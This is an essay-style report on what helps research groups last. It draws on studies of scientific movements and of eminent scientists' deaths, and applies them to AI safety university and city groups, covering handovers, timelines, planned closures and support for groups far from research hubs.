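Murray's history also suggests that a rebellious group may depend on established researchers. The linguists who developed generative grammar, the approach associated with Noam Chomsky, increasingly presented their work as a revolution. But Murray found that members of the older school, including Bernard Bloch, the longtime editor of the journal *Language*, had promoted the generative linguists' early research.

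| Study | Cases | Were failures included? |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and Mullins, 1972 | Coherent groups in several sciences | No |
| Mullins, 1972 | The phage group | No |
| Mullins, 1973 | Theory groups in American sociology | Some groups that had faded, but all had formed |
| Crane, 1972 | Two established research areas | No |
| Farrell, 2001 | Well-known circles of artists, writers and reformers | No |
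| Parker, 2025 | The Resilience Alliance | No, though the group went through a crisis |
| Murray, 1994 | North American linguistics | Yes, including theorists who never attracted a group |

Even Murray's isolated scholars were prominent enough to appear in a history of their subject. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) complained that researchers had produced many case studies but few general explanations. They proposed their own theory, but *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022) still described the best way to grow a new field as unclear.

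### What happens after an eminent scientist dies

Leaders often leave when a group is already in trouble, which makes it hard to measure how much the group depended on them. Sudden deaths provide better evidence because they are usually unrelated to how well the leader's colleagues are doing.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent scientists who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. The results suggested that the star's influence depended more on shared ideas than on physical proximity or close social ties.

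Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied whole subjects as well as collaborators. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They took papers from the last five years of each scientist's life and used a text-matching algorithm to find other papers on the same topics. This produced 3,076 small subfields, with a median of 58 papers each by the year of the death. They then compared the change in publications after the death with the change over the same years in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. They excluded the leading scientists' own papers, because a death would end those anyway.

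Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the rise added more papers than the fall removed. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, collaborators would write about nine instead of 11, and others about 97 instead of 89. The total would rise by about five, close to the direct estimate of 5.2%, though that estimate is uncertain and there may have been no overall increase.

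Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its main topics but drew on newer research and on ideas from other subfields, and they were not necessarily early in their careers. Their arrival helped to raise by about 38% the number of non-collaborators' papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations, with no clear change in the number of little-cited papers. But the newcomers didn't publish more overall. They seem to have moved their effort from other subjects, so it's unclear how much science as a whole gained.

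The stars had rarely kept outsiders away through official positions. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that reviewed grants for the main US funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such prominent people. In support of this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, compared with 4% for the others. Newcomers also seemed less likely to enter subfields where the existing researchers mostly worked with one another, but that difference could be due to chance.

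### Why the two effects matter differently for a reading group

The fall is among the leader's collaborators, while the rise is in the subject they worked on. A reading group's members are in the collaborators' position. If the only person who can suggest a research question leaves, the others may stop doing research, even if people at another university later take up the subject. Their own university may have nobody who was waiting for the leader to leave before working on the topic.

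A prominent researcher can make the people nearby more productive and still discourage others from trying different ideas. Someone trying to build a whole research field might therefore decide against supporting only that researcher's group, because doing so would help its members but might narrow the field.

A dominant organizer might have the second effect on a small group too. The vegan club's founder noticed that other people began offering ideas only once the founder spoke less. An organizer could encourage this sooner by letting newer members choose the papers or lead a project while someone is still there to help them. This would be closer to what happens after a star's death than training a successor to repeat the old programme, though nobody seems to have tested it.

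The percentages don't apply to students. Losing an organizer to graduation might do less damage than a death, because graduation is predictable and a graduate can still answer questions. But the stars' collaborators were mostly established scientists who could get their own grants, while undergraduates who lose their only mentor have much less other support. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, for example to pure mathematics, where research teams are often very small.

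Groups built around one person are common in research. *Evolution of Cooperation Patterns in Psoriasis Research* maps who wrote papers together between 1942 and 2013. Many of the clusters centred on a single prominent investigator, while in others the members were closely connected and nobody stood out. The map doesn't show which kind lasted longer.

### Harvard and MIT

The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment expanded from a single paper-reading group in the autumn of 2022. They received more than 230 applications for their technical introductory course that term and enrolled about 130 people in 13 weekly groups. About 60 of them, or 46%, were still attending near the end of term.

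They began with advantages that few student groups have. All but one of the facilitators had researched the subject they taught, and most were doctoral students. More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week. The groups held two retreats, for 85 people in total, where students met professional researchers. Several participants said afterwards that they were much more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field.

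More people dropped out of the MIT group than the Harvard group. The Harvard group had a well-placed office where members worked, met and socialized, while the MIT group met in classrooms across the campus. This fits the theory that a group needs a base, and the comparison is better than most because the two groups' organizers worked closely together. But the organizers listed other possible causes, including that the MIT group started later, fewer friends joined it together, and MIT students disliked the format.

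Rapid growth also drew the MIT group's attention away from research. The introductory course took up most of the organizers' time, and the group did not run advanced meetings until late in the term. The research programme started in late October, so most of its students did little research that term. One organizer guessed there were six to ten projects with one to three students each, and thought they were mostly useful for learning. The organizer advised groups without experienced mentors to teach machine learning skills first, because a poorly supervised project can put students off the subject.

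A smaller MIT reading group on the science of deep learning had about eight active participants. It was meant to attract new people and wasn't very good at that, but it kept experienced members involved and produced research ideas. An organizer who judged it by attendance would have missed its main benefit.

Both organizations outlived their first leaders. The Harvard group later became the AI Safety Student Team, and in 2025 it and MIT AI Alignment were still running courses for newcomers. By then, most of the undergraduates involved in 2022 would have graduated. A separate organization, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, began hiring staff in late 2022 to support alignment work in the area. Because the groups had its help, their survival is weak evidence about what students could keep going on their own.

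### Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's organizers reported that more than 15 members had moved into paid fellowships and full-time roles in AI safety during 2025–26, which they called an outlier year. Destinations included Anthropic's fellowship and METR, which evaluates AI systems. The organizers also noted that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to work in AI safety long-term, had shown an interest early on, so some might have found such jobs without the group.

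These results show that the group can help people start careers, but a research community also needs some of them to stay and teach others. Suppose each experienced member can mentor for *m* years, takes on *n* new people a year, and a share *s* of those people become mentors in the same group. The average number of new mentors each one produces is:

R = m × n × s

If each mentor produces fewer than one new mentor on average (R < 1), the group will eventually run out of mentors unless it finds them elsewhere. Suppose an undergraduate has one year left after learning enough to mentor, takes on two people, and 30% of them become mentors. R is then 0.6, and ten mentors would be followed by six, then about four, then about two. A doctoral student who could mentor for three years at the same rate would have an R of 1.8. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few doctoral students could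 matter more than a large introductory course. Success can also weaken a group, because members who leave early for jobs elsewhere mentor fewer people or never become mentors.

Geneticists at a federal university in southern Brazil make a similar point in *Remembering the past*, an account of their own long-lived research group. They compare training a scientist to teaching a craft, and say research groups rarely last many years because training is slow and favourable conditions may not continue.

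Georgia Tech's group has tried several ways to get more members into research. It asked graduates of its introductory course to choose possible mentors from an outside programme, propose ideas and do a short piece of research. It also offered to help them contact the mentors. None went on to pursue a project independently. A reading group for graduate students did a little better. About eight people usually came, five of them regularly, and it led to one research project.

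The university's staff may give the group a more lasting base. The organizers met about eight professors, which led to several new projects. At least six professors said they would contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of computing approved the idea. The group also got a free conference room. It is easy for a professor to make a verbal promise, but a working centre could keep mentors at Georgia Tech long after the current students leave.

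At the University of Chicago, experienced student organizers manage research projects, so outside mentors need to give only a little time. One organizer there considers this arrangement successful, especially for first-year students who have never done research. It could suit a university with few interested professors, though the students who manage the projects will eventually graduate.

### Communities that began online

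EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had not made available to download. They released a large training dataset that December and then a series of models that other researchers could use. EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in 2023. By then its three best-known founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, had moved to other AI organizations.

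EleutherAI had a shared project almost from the start, which fits Mullins's emphasis on a research programme. New volunteers could see what needed doing and help from anywhere. But companies donated the expensive computing power needed to train large models, and the timing was unusually good because many researchers wanted an open model.

ML Collective is closer to an ordinary reading group. Rosanne Liu started a weekly reading group on deep learning at Uber's AI lab in 2018 and later opened it to the public. In 2020 Liu and Jason Yosinski founded ML Collective, a non-profit that helps people without a lab do research together, and the reading group continued as part of it. Both founders were already experienced researchers, so members had someone to learn from. That guidance was the main thing that made research possible, and a student who copied only the weekly talks would lack it.

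### How strong is the evidence for each factor?

In the table below, "moderate" means at least one good study supports an important part of the claim, though in a different setting. "Weak" means the support comes mainly from case studies or organizers' accounts. No factor has strong evidence, which would require studies that follow many young groups, including those that fail.

| Possible predictor | Best support | Main problem | Evidence |
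|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research output | Mullins's emphasis on a research programme; EleutherAI | Producing research is part of what makes a group a research community | Weak |
| Senior mentors | The lasting fall in collaborators' output after a star's death | The collaborators were scientists, not students | Moderate |
| Several leaders | Open-source projects often fail after losing their core developers | No study here compared similar research groups with one leader and with several | Weak |
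| An institutional base | Mullins's cases; better retention at Harvard than at MIT | Successful groups find it easier to get space and money | Weak |
| Recruitment | Newcomers' contributions after a star's death | Those newcomers were mostly trained scientists changing subject | Moderate for fields, weak for student groups |

A student group can't last without new members, so the grade for recruitment rates how much it helps. Whom a group recruits may matter more than how many. The Harvard and MIT groups enrolled about 130 people in one term and still had trouble giving their existing members research to do, while the eight people in the deep learning group were already producing ideas.

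Shared output is worth trying despite the weak evidence, because a group can start small. Two or three members could try to reproduce one result from a paper the group has read and present what they find. They would learn whether they enjoy research and have time for it, and the organizer would learn whether the group needs a mentor before it plans anything larger.

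## Is it a failure when a group ends?

A group that closes after several members go into alignment research may have achieved more than one that meets for ten years without any member doing so. But students who arrive the following autumn will have no group to join. How much that matters depends largely on whether somebody would start another one, and on how much time new researchers will have to make a difference.

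### The case for keeping a group going

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a guide Josh Thorsteinson wrote in early 2025, assumes that advanced AI may be close. It still suggests trying to keep a group going, because capable new students arrive every year and AI may take longer than organizers expect. The guide adds that students distressed about AI need people who understand their concerns, and that emotional support could become a group's most important function. Counting research jobs would not measure that benefit.

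Some researchers credit a group that already existed when they needed it. Asya collected several of their accounts, choosing them partly because they were successes. One is from Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, made most of his close friends there, and thinks that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused". Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, became the team's director after older students graduated. But Wu had started with seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall, before Harvard had a formal AI safety group. The company of interested older students helped him at first, and that doesn't require a long-lived organization.

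A group's reputation can build up too. Thorsteinson's guide predicts that new members will be about as capable as current ones, so a strong group should keep attracting strong students, and a weak group may keep attracting weak ones.

The burden of restarting a group falls mainly on the person who does it. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, point out that the early work takes a lot of time, and that the students best suited to it are often busy with other ambitious projects. Someone who takes over an existing group avoids much of this work. However, Chin and Rodskog lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which helps founders look for co-organizers, build a website and plan their first term. If the initiative makes starting a group much easier, there will be less reason to save every existing one.

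### The case against making persistence the goal

An early critique, *Many university community builders are considering pivoting their groups hard towards AI*, argued that campus communities waste organizers' time. Technical hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood had attracted about 100 applicants per place, and the critic doubted that a community could last if fewer than 1% of its members would find jobs in the field. The critic advised organizers to leave their groups and recruit people for AI safety jobs instead. In the discussion that followed, the critic added that clubs spend a lot of time on activities that don't develop skills, and that online courses and shared workshops could do most of the same work more efficiently.

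One reply said the job advertisements set so few requirements that the number of applicants revealed little about a qualified student's chances. It also noted that general AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get. The 1% figure now looks too pessimistic, at least for the strongest groups. Georgia Tech's 15 or more placements in 2025–26 would exceed 1% even if the group had 1,000 members.

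Shared programmes also have limited room. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its research mentoring programme, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the other applicants were probably not ready for research, but a local group could help some of them prepare.

The time that organizing takes is harder to dismiss. Thorsteinson's guide advises people already doing valuable research full-time not to give it up to organize more, because the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own. One person who replied regretted much of the time they had spent starting a college club and thought they had achieved significantly more through direct work.

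That advice suits future researchers better than people who want to run organizations. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) argues that the field is short of programme managers, founders and other generalists, and Kairos has looked for them among group organizers. Kairos runs a residency for generalists, so it has a stake in this argument, but it was also advertising several generalist jobs in 2026. An organizer who prefers research can reduce the conflict between organizing and research by running a reading group on papers they wanted to read anyway, as Thorsteinson suggests.

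A weak group could do harm as well as waste time. Good students whose first meeting is badly run may lose interest in the subject. A weak group may also keep a better one from forming. The Seeding Initiative looks for founders at universities without a group, so it might overlook a university where three people meet irregularly. This is probably uncommon, though. Chin and Rodskog describe founders as extremely rare, so most universities have nobody who would start a better group if the weak one ended.

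### If advanced AI is close

In a June 2022 comment on *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Thomas Woodside wrote that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were five years away, movement building among undergraduates would not matter at all. Thorsteinson's guide is milder. It advises groups to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two or three years, and to steer technically skilled students towards governance if they would need longer. It quotes a forecast of even odds that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027.

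One commenter thought the guide overstated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter said people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work, so undergraduates might be the better choice if they had only two years. Thorsteinson found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve.

Since then, some forecasters have moved their dates even earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, about the date in Woodside's comment, unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development. But Kaufman joined the Harvard group, which began expanding in 2022, and was already working at Redwood by early 2026. Even if the forecast is right, five years was long enough for some undergraduates to go from a reading group to a job in the field.

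When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that the most promising people in its programmes would take one to three years to have an impact. In 2026 it lowered this to about five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs.

The estimate rests on what Kairos's staff have noticed about perhaps the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Kairos doesn't say how many people this covers, when it starts counting or what qualifies as impact. If staff consider people promising partly because they move quickly, the estimate will be too low for everyone else. Recent participants can also lower it, because someone who joined nine months ago and will take two years to contribute is not yet in the average.

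Others report similar speeds. Chin and Rodskog write that it is not uncommon for strong students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. According to a reply in the comments on Asya's post, many people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. These reports are not independent checks, because Coefficient Giving, where Asya works, funds Kairos, which funds the Seeding Initiative. They make it plausible that some students contribute within a year, but provide little evidence about the typical member of a reading group.

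Groups may also end sooner when students start their careers faster. A student who joins in September and leaves for a research job in May can't organize the group the following year. Antonio's advice to plan a handover a year or more ahead is hard to follow if the best candidates may be gone by then.

Slower work could still be worthwhile if AI takes longer to develop. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes outreach to college students as much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens by 2035 or 2045. But it also says that people would lose something by postponing all the work suited to longer timelines.

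In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning around a single date for transformative AI. He lists training students and building communities among the projects that can bring substantial benefits after several years. In March 2026 he put the chance of AI transforming the world within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years would keep about 80% of its expected value. Someone who accepts the forecast by Lifland and colleagues would discount the project's value far more.

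### Four people once or one person a year

Suppose a fast group places four people in alignment jobs in its only year and then closes. A steady group places one person in every year it runs, and each yearly handover succeeds with probability p. Assume for now that all placements are equally valuable, that none of these people would have entered the field without their group, and that neither group restarts. The steady group's expected number of placements is:

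1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

This exceeds four only if p is above 75%. If p is 90%, the steady group can expect ten placements in the long run, but it needs five years to pass the fast group's total. Even if every handover succeeded, the steady group would take four years to match that total.

Now let h be the chance each year that further placements stop mattering, for example because AI has taken over the research. The expected number of useful placements becomes:

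1/(1 − p(1 − h))

| Chance that a handover succeeds | h = 0% | h = 5% | h = 20% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The steady group does better wherever the figure is above four. Ord's one-in-five chance over five years is about 4% a year, and at that rate the steady group would do better if its handovers were reliable. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is closer to the last column, where the fast group does better even if every handover succeeds. That column may be too harsh, since people who go into policy could still be useful after AI automates research.

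Timing matters even if the work is not at risk of suddenly becoming obsolete, because people who start earlier can do more of it. If placements happen at the end of each year and the work stops mattering after exactly ten years, the fast group's four people contribute a total of 36 years of work. A steady group with a 90% chance of surviving each handover would place about six people on average but contribute only about 35 years.

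Other assumptions can reverse the result. The fast group's members may have been so keen that two of the four would have found similar jobs anyway. If everyone in the steady group still needed its help, the steady group would do better whenever p was above 50%, ignoring h. But if new founders started another fast group every three years, the university would average 1.3 placements a year, more than the steady group would even if it never closed.

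Organizers rarely face such a clear-cut choice. A group that can place four people in a year can probably also find someone to run it the next autumn. Closing makes the most sense when the only person willing to run the group has better work to do.

### What a planned closure should leave behind

An organizer who can't find a successor could announce in February that the group will close in May unless someone takes over. This gives hesitant members a deadline and leaves time to show any volunteer how the group works.

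If nobody takes over, the organizer should leave much the same record as they would for a successor. Thorsteinson's guide recommends documenting each role, the group's accounts and assets, and its past successes and failures. A department administrator or students' union could keep the record, with any passwords stored separately. The organizer should also give future students permission to use the group's name and materials, since a lack of permission has hindered people trying to rescue open-source projects.

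The remaining members need somewhere to go. The organizer can point them to an online course or a nearby group and introduce aspiring researchers to possible mentors. Kairos is also piloting Talent Commons, a database that organizations can use to find promising people. Participants can view their profiles and opt out, so an organizer could tell members about it and let them decide.

The organizer should also tell the Seeding Initiative that the group has closed, so that it can look for a new founder at the university. The group's website should say when it closed and why, so that a student who finds the page years later can tell whether it ended because of low attendance or because its members all found jobs.

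## What is different far from the hubs, and how should support there be designed?

Groups far from the hubs can recruit capable students, but they have few senior researchers to advise them and few local jobs for graduating members. Ambitious members, who tend to be the group's likely next organizers, often have to move away to work in the field. Asking them to stay for the group's sake would be hard to justify, since researchers seem to gain from working near others in their field. Organizers in Buenos Aires and Cape Town are trying to create paid research work locally. Their results are encouraging, but it's too early to tell whether people will stay.

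### Where the jobs, researchers and groups are

A hub here means a city with many alignment researchers and employers. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, followed by smaller concentrations in cities such as Boston, Toronto and Singapore. Some groups elsewhere also call themselves hubs, but they are much smaller.

Most AI safety and policy jobs have been in San Francisco and London. A reply to *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* counted 112 such jobs on the board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. San Francisco had 61 and London had 16, together 69% of the total, and the other 35 included remote jobs. That count appears to be a few years old. *AI Engineering (2026)* gives a job board's own figures for AI jobs of every kind. In April 2026, 48% were in the San Francisco Bay Area, 10% in New York and 6% in London.

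*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of AI safety and security postings from the 80,000 Hours board, up to March 2026. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, posted 253 of them, and the UK AI Security Institute, based in London, posted 215, which together make up 13% of the total. London may be gaining ground, since *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI taking record amounts of office space there.

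AI researchers in general are spread differently from those who work on safety. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that American universities and companies lead in safety research and Chinese ones are less prominent, though it defines the field broadly enough to include fairness. A student far from a hub may therefore find a professor who can supervise a machine learning project but not one who works on alignment.

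Alignment groups are far more scattered than alignment jobs. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* counts more than 100 in-person AI safety communities. Alignment Ecosystem Development's March 2026 directory includes student groups at three Nigerian universities and two Indian ones, groups in Hungary, Bulgaria and Croatia, and a shared office in Belgrade. In many of these places, students can learn about alignment but can't find a job in it.

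### How distance weakens a group

Mentors are scarce far from the hubs partly because the field is new there. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region, dates the oldest AI safety efforts there to 2022, so almost nobody in the region has had time to become senior in the field. The survey also found no university laboratory in Latin America devoted to technical alignment research. A student in Bogotá or Lima who finishes an introductory course therefore has to look abroad for a supervisor.

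Local jobs are scarce because most specialist employers are small and cluster in the hubs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, two of the better-known organizations that test AI systems. Remote work helps, but remote employers may pay more to people who live in a hub. In 2026 Kairos, whose staff mostly work remotely, advertised senior posts at up to $195,000, or up to $270,000 for people in the Bay Area. Much of the difference would go on rent, but it gives people another reason to move.

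Visas stop some people from moving at all, and time zones limit what they can do from home. A class that starts at 9.30 a.m. on a Saturday in Sydney in March starts on Friday afternoon in San Francisco and at 10.30 p.m. on Friday in London. Cape Town is within two hours of London all year, so weekly calls with British mentors are much easier from there.

Members who leave for a hub also reduce the number of possible successors. In the earlier example, if the strongest of three candidates leaves for London every spring, the group's chance of surviving five handovers falls from 30% to 11%. The loss may be worse, because the person who leaves is probably also the one who can explain the papers.

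A group doesn't always decline when its leaders leave. A former director of the University of Wisconsin's group now works at Kairos and advises the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, yet the directory still listed the group as very active. People who leave can also help from a distance. A Colombian alignment engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk by video at a research weekend in Bogotá, and other mentors joined online from Europe. Some students may also join a group because it could lead to a job abroad, so a group that discouraged people from leaving might attract fewer members.

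### What working near other researchers adds

Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) uses patents to study what happens when American inventors move between cities. The ten largest computer science clusters contained about 70% of the field's inventors. When inventors moved to a city with more people in their field, they produced more and better patents. A 10% larger cluster was associated with roughly 0.7% more patents per inventor. If that relationship held over much larger differences, an inventor in a cluster ten times the size would produce about 17% more patents.

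People who move to a large cluster might have done well anyway, so Moretti also looked at inventors who stayed in Rochester, New York, as their cluster shrank. The camera company Kodak, which was based there, declined as digital photography spread. Rochester inventors who worked for other companies, in fields unrelated to photography, became about a fifth less productive relative to similar inventors elsewhere. The remaining members of a reading group could be affected in the same way when its best researchers leave, although students in a reading group depend on one another in different ways from inventors.

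Lin, Frey and Wu reached a similar conclusion about teams in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), using some 20 million research papers and 4 million patents. Teams whose members worked in different places were less likely to produce disruptive work, meaning work that later researchers cite instead of the older work it built on. Members of these teams were more likely to share technical tasks and less likely to conceive the research together.

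However, Frey and Giorgio Presidente's *Disrupting Science*, which also compared remote and on-site teams over several decades, found that remote teams were no longer at a disadvantage in the 2010s. The two analyses are hard to reconcile. Neither is an experiment, and scientists who collaborate across continents may differ in other ways from those who work on the same site.

Beginners may need proximity more than experts do. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company with two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more comments on their code, an advantage that mostly disappeared when the offices closed during the pandemic. But sitting together also led engineers to write less code, especially senior engineers, who were presumably spending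 time helping others. A mentor in a hub might likewise be more useful to students in the same building, but get less of their own research done.

For a distant group, these studies suggest spending scarce travel money when people are choosing a research question. Members can then run experiments and fix code over video calls. None of the studies involved students, so this is only a reasonable guess.

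### Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) started in 2024 around the University of Buenos Aires. One of its founders says an enthusiastic faculty member helped a lot at the beginning by emailing students on the group's behalf, vouching for it and coming to most of the sessions. Few professors would do so much for a new student group, but the help required no knowledge of alignment.

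According to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, the community has more than 250 members, and its monthly events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers. More than 80 people have taken BAISH's courses. BAISH says it was instrumental in placing at least five members, including its own directors, in full-time AI safety jobs, and that it helped 20 get into training programmes or fellowships elsewhere.

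BAISH's most unusual activity is a local research scholarship, AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), which supported six people in the second half of 2025 and was due to take 15 in its next round. Scholars work 20 hours a week for six months and receive $600 a month plus a computing budget. BAISH's *Our Team* lists a co-founder, Eitan Sprejer, as a full-time researcher supported by AISAR and a fellowship from Apart Research, an organization that runs research hackathons. The scholarship has therefore helped keep at least one organizer in research without a job in a hub.

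The arrangement is still fragile. Sixteen volunteers with limited hours run BAISH. It lists $60,500 in grants, but said in the appeal that the funding it had received by then could not pay salaries, so its directors donated money to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* praises members' research but notes that they produce most of it at hackathons and workshops, without a permanent laboratory where one project could lead to the next.

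### Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa took a more expensive approach. From January to April 2026, it brought ten researchers to Cape Town to work on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. It accepted about one applicant in 100, and the researchers came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil and several other countries. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. Research managers gave guidance and career advice throughout.

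Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal for donations written before the programme began, put the cost at about $20,500 per person. Stipends made up 46% of this, or roughly $3,100 a month, accommodation 10%, and research managers' salaries 9%. The organizers presented Cape Town as cheaper than Britain or the United States, and as an option for people who would struggle to get visas for either.

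The shared location gave fellows colleagues nearby even if their mentors were abroad, which remote mentoring alone does not do. It's less clear how much the programme did for local students. A fellow who comes from Singapore and leaves in April won't be running a reading group in Cape Town the following year. However, more than 80 people came to the closing presentations, and a second organization, PIBBSS, planned a three-month fellowship in the city from November 2026.

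The University of Cape Town may prove more important than either fellowship. It was a partner in the first, and in 2025 it helped launch a research centre on AI safety, peace and security with support from Canadian and British government agencies (AI4D, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, 2025). A university centre can employ people for years, and this one doesn't rely on the charities that fund most AI safety groups.

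### Australia and remote mentoring

TARA, the Saturday course that charged a deposit, was for people who couldn't leave a job, a degree or a family to train abroad. Participants in Sydney and Melbourne shared one remote teaching assistant. During the three-week project phase, 84% were very or extremely satisfied with the support they got from peers, organizers and the assistant. Adding another participant would have cost only A$382, because the same assistant could have helped more people.

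By the time of the report, one participant had an offer from a research programme, three had part-time AI safety work, and another was turning a project into a paper. The organizers admitted they hadn't provided enough support or connections after the course ended. Somebody has to introduce graduates in Melbourne to employers, whereas a graduate in a hub might meet one at a talk the following week.

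SPAR, the research programme run by Kairos, matches people with mentors who mostly supervise them online, part-time, so they don't need to travel. But the number of mentors is limited, applications more than doubled in six months, and roughly nine in ten applicants will probably miss out. Yixiong and Parv found that SPAR filled quickly even for students at Georgia Tech. A distant group that relies on SPAR for research will have none to offer most of its members in a given term.

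Kairos plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, which could create more places. A regional group might do something similar by pairing a local machine learning professor with an alignment researcher abroad. The professor can check the experiments, and the researcher can join once a month to discuss whether the experiments answer a useful question.

### Bogotá, India and Mexico

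In 2026 Apart Research organized a weekend hackathon with in-person sites in 17 cities across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes how a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon set up the Bogota site in six weeks. Thirty-three people came and 25 submitted a report. Teams at the site won two of the six prizes and two of the seven honorable mentions, out of 216 entries.

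The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, not counting the organizer's unpaid time or the judging and prizes that Apart Research provided. It received 179 applications. The organizer therefore thought that money and talent were not the main constraints. People wanted to continue afterwards, but a volunteer with a full-time job couldn't do enough to help them.

Six of Bogotá's 11 projects ranked in the top fifth, compared with 24 of 118, or about a fifth, across all the other host cities. New Delhi had two of 21 and Bengaluru had two of 14. The organizer believes Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors available all weekend. That might explain its success, but so might a few unusually strong teams.

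### Efforts that stopped

Latin America's two best-known training programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have both closed. The regional survey attributes the closures to how thin the field was, but doesn't explain what happened to each programme. Still, according to a Manifund report, six of the 24 participants in a Condor Camp in South Africa in November 2024 founded the first AI safety groups at two universities, Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Neither group is listed under its own name in the March 2026 directory, though the directory may have missed them.

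The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS), which aimed to connect people whose work was isolated and underfunded, had an even shorter active life. BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event* records 64 people at its online launch in June 2025, but by March 2026 the directory listed it as inactive. A network like this depends on volunteers who already run local groups, and when they are busy, the network is easier to neglect than the local group.

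Groups in richer places also stop, even in hubs. AI Safety Uppsala, in Sweden, became inactive because its original organizer no longer had time, and the directory also lists inactive groups in London and Oxford. But a Londoner whose group closes can go to another one the same week.

### Many new groups or a few deep ones?

The argument for starting many groups is that nobody knows where the strongest students are. The Seeding Initiative estimates that even among the top 30 US universities, those without a group have about 200,000 students. The number must be far larger outside the United States, and the initiative, which began with American universities, is starting to expand abroad. Holding an event at a second site also reaches people who wouldn't travel. For this reason, AI Safety México took on the extra logistics of holding the hackathon in both Mérida and Guadalajara.

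An established group can offer mentoring and research, which a new one usually can't. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative credits its strong results in 2025–26 partly to picking out promising members and investing heavily in them. BAISH has scholarships, courses and published papers because it concentrates its efforts in one city. If its country instead had six groups with three volunteers each, probably none would run a scholarship.

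The case for concentrating support on a few groups seems stronger far from the hubs, where experienced people are so scarce. A funder could build one group that can supervise research, then ask it to help start others nearby. The evidence for this approach is weak, though, because the Georgia Tech and Buenos Aires groups are known for having succeeded, and there is no comparable list of groups that received a lot of attention and still failed.

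### Student groups or city groups?

A city group can keep its organizers after they graduate, and it can include engineers and academics who might become mentors. It also suits people who already have careers. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that experienced professionals often cannot move, so the field loses them if all the work is elsewhere.

City groups struggle to stay active. The directory listed the groups in Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Brisbane and Wellington as "semi-active" and the one in Auckland as inactive, while a student group in Queensland was active. This fits the 2019 survey, in which city organizers were less confident than student organizers that their groups would continue.

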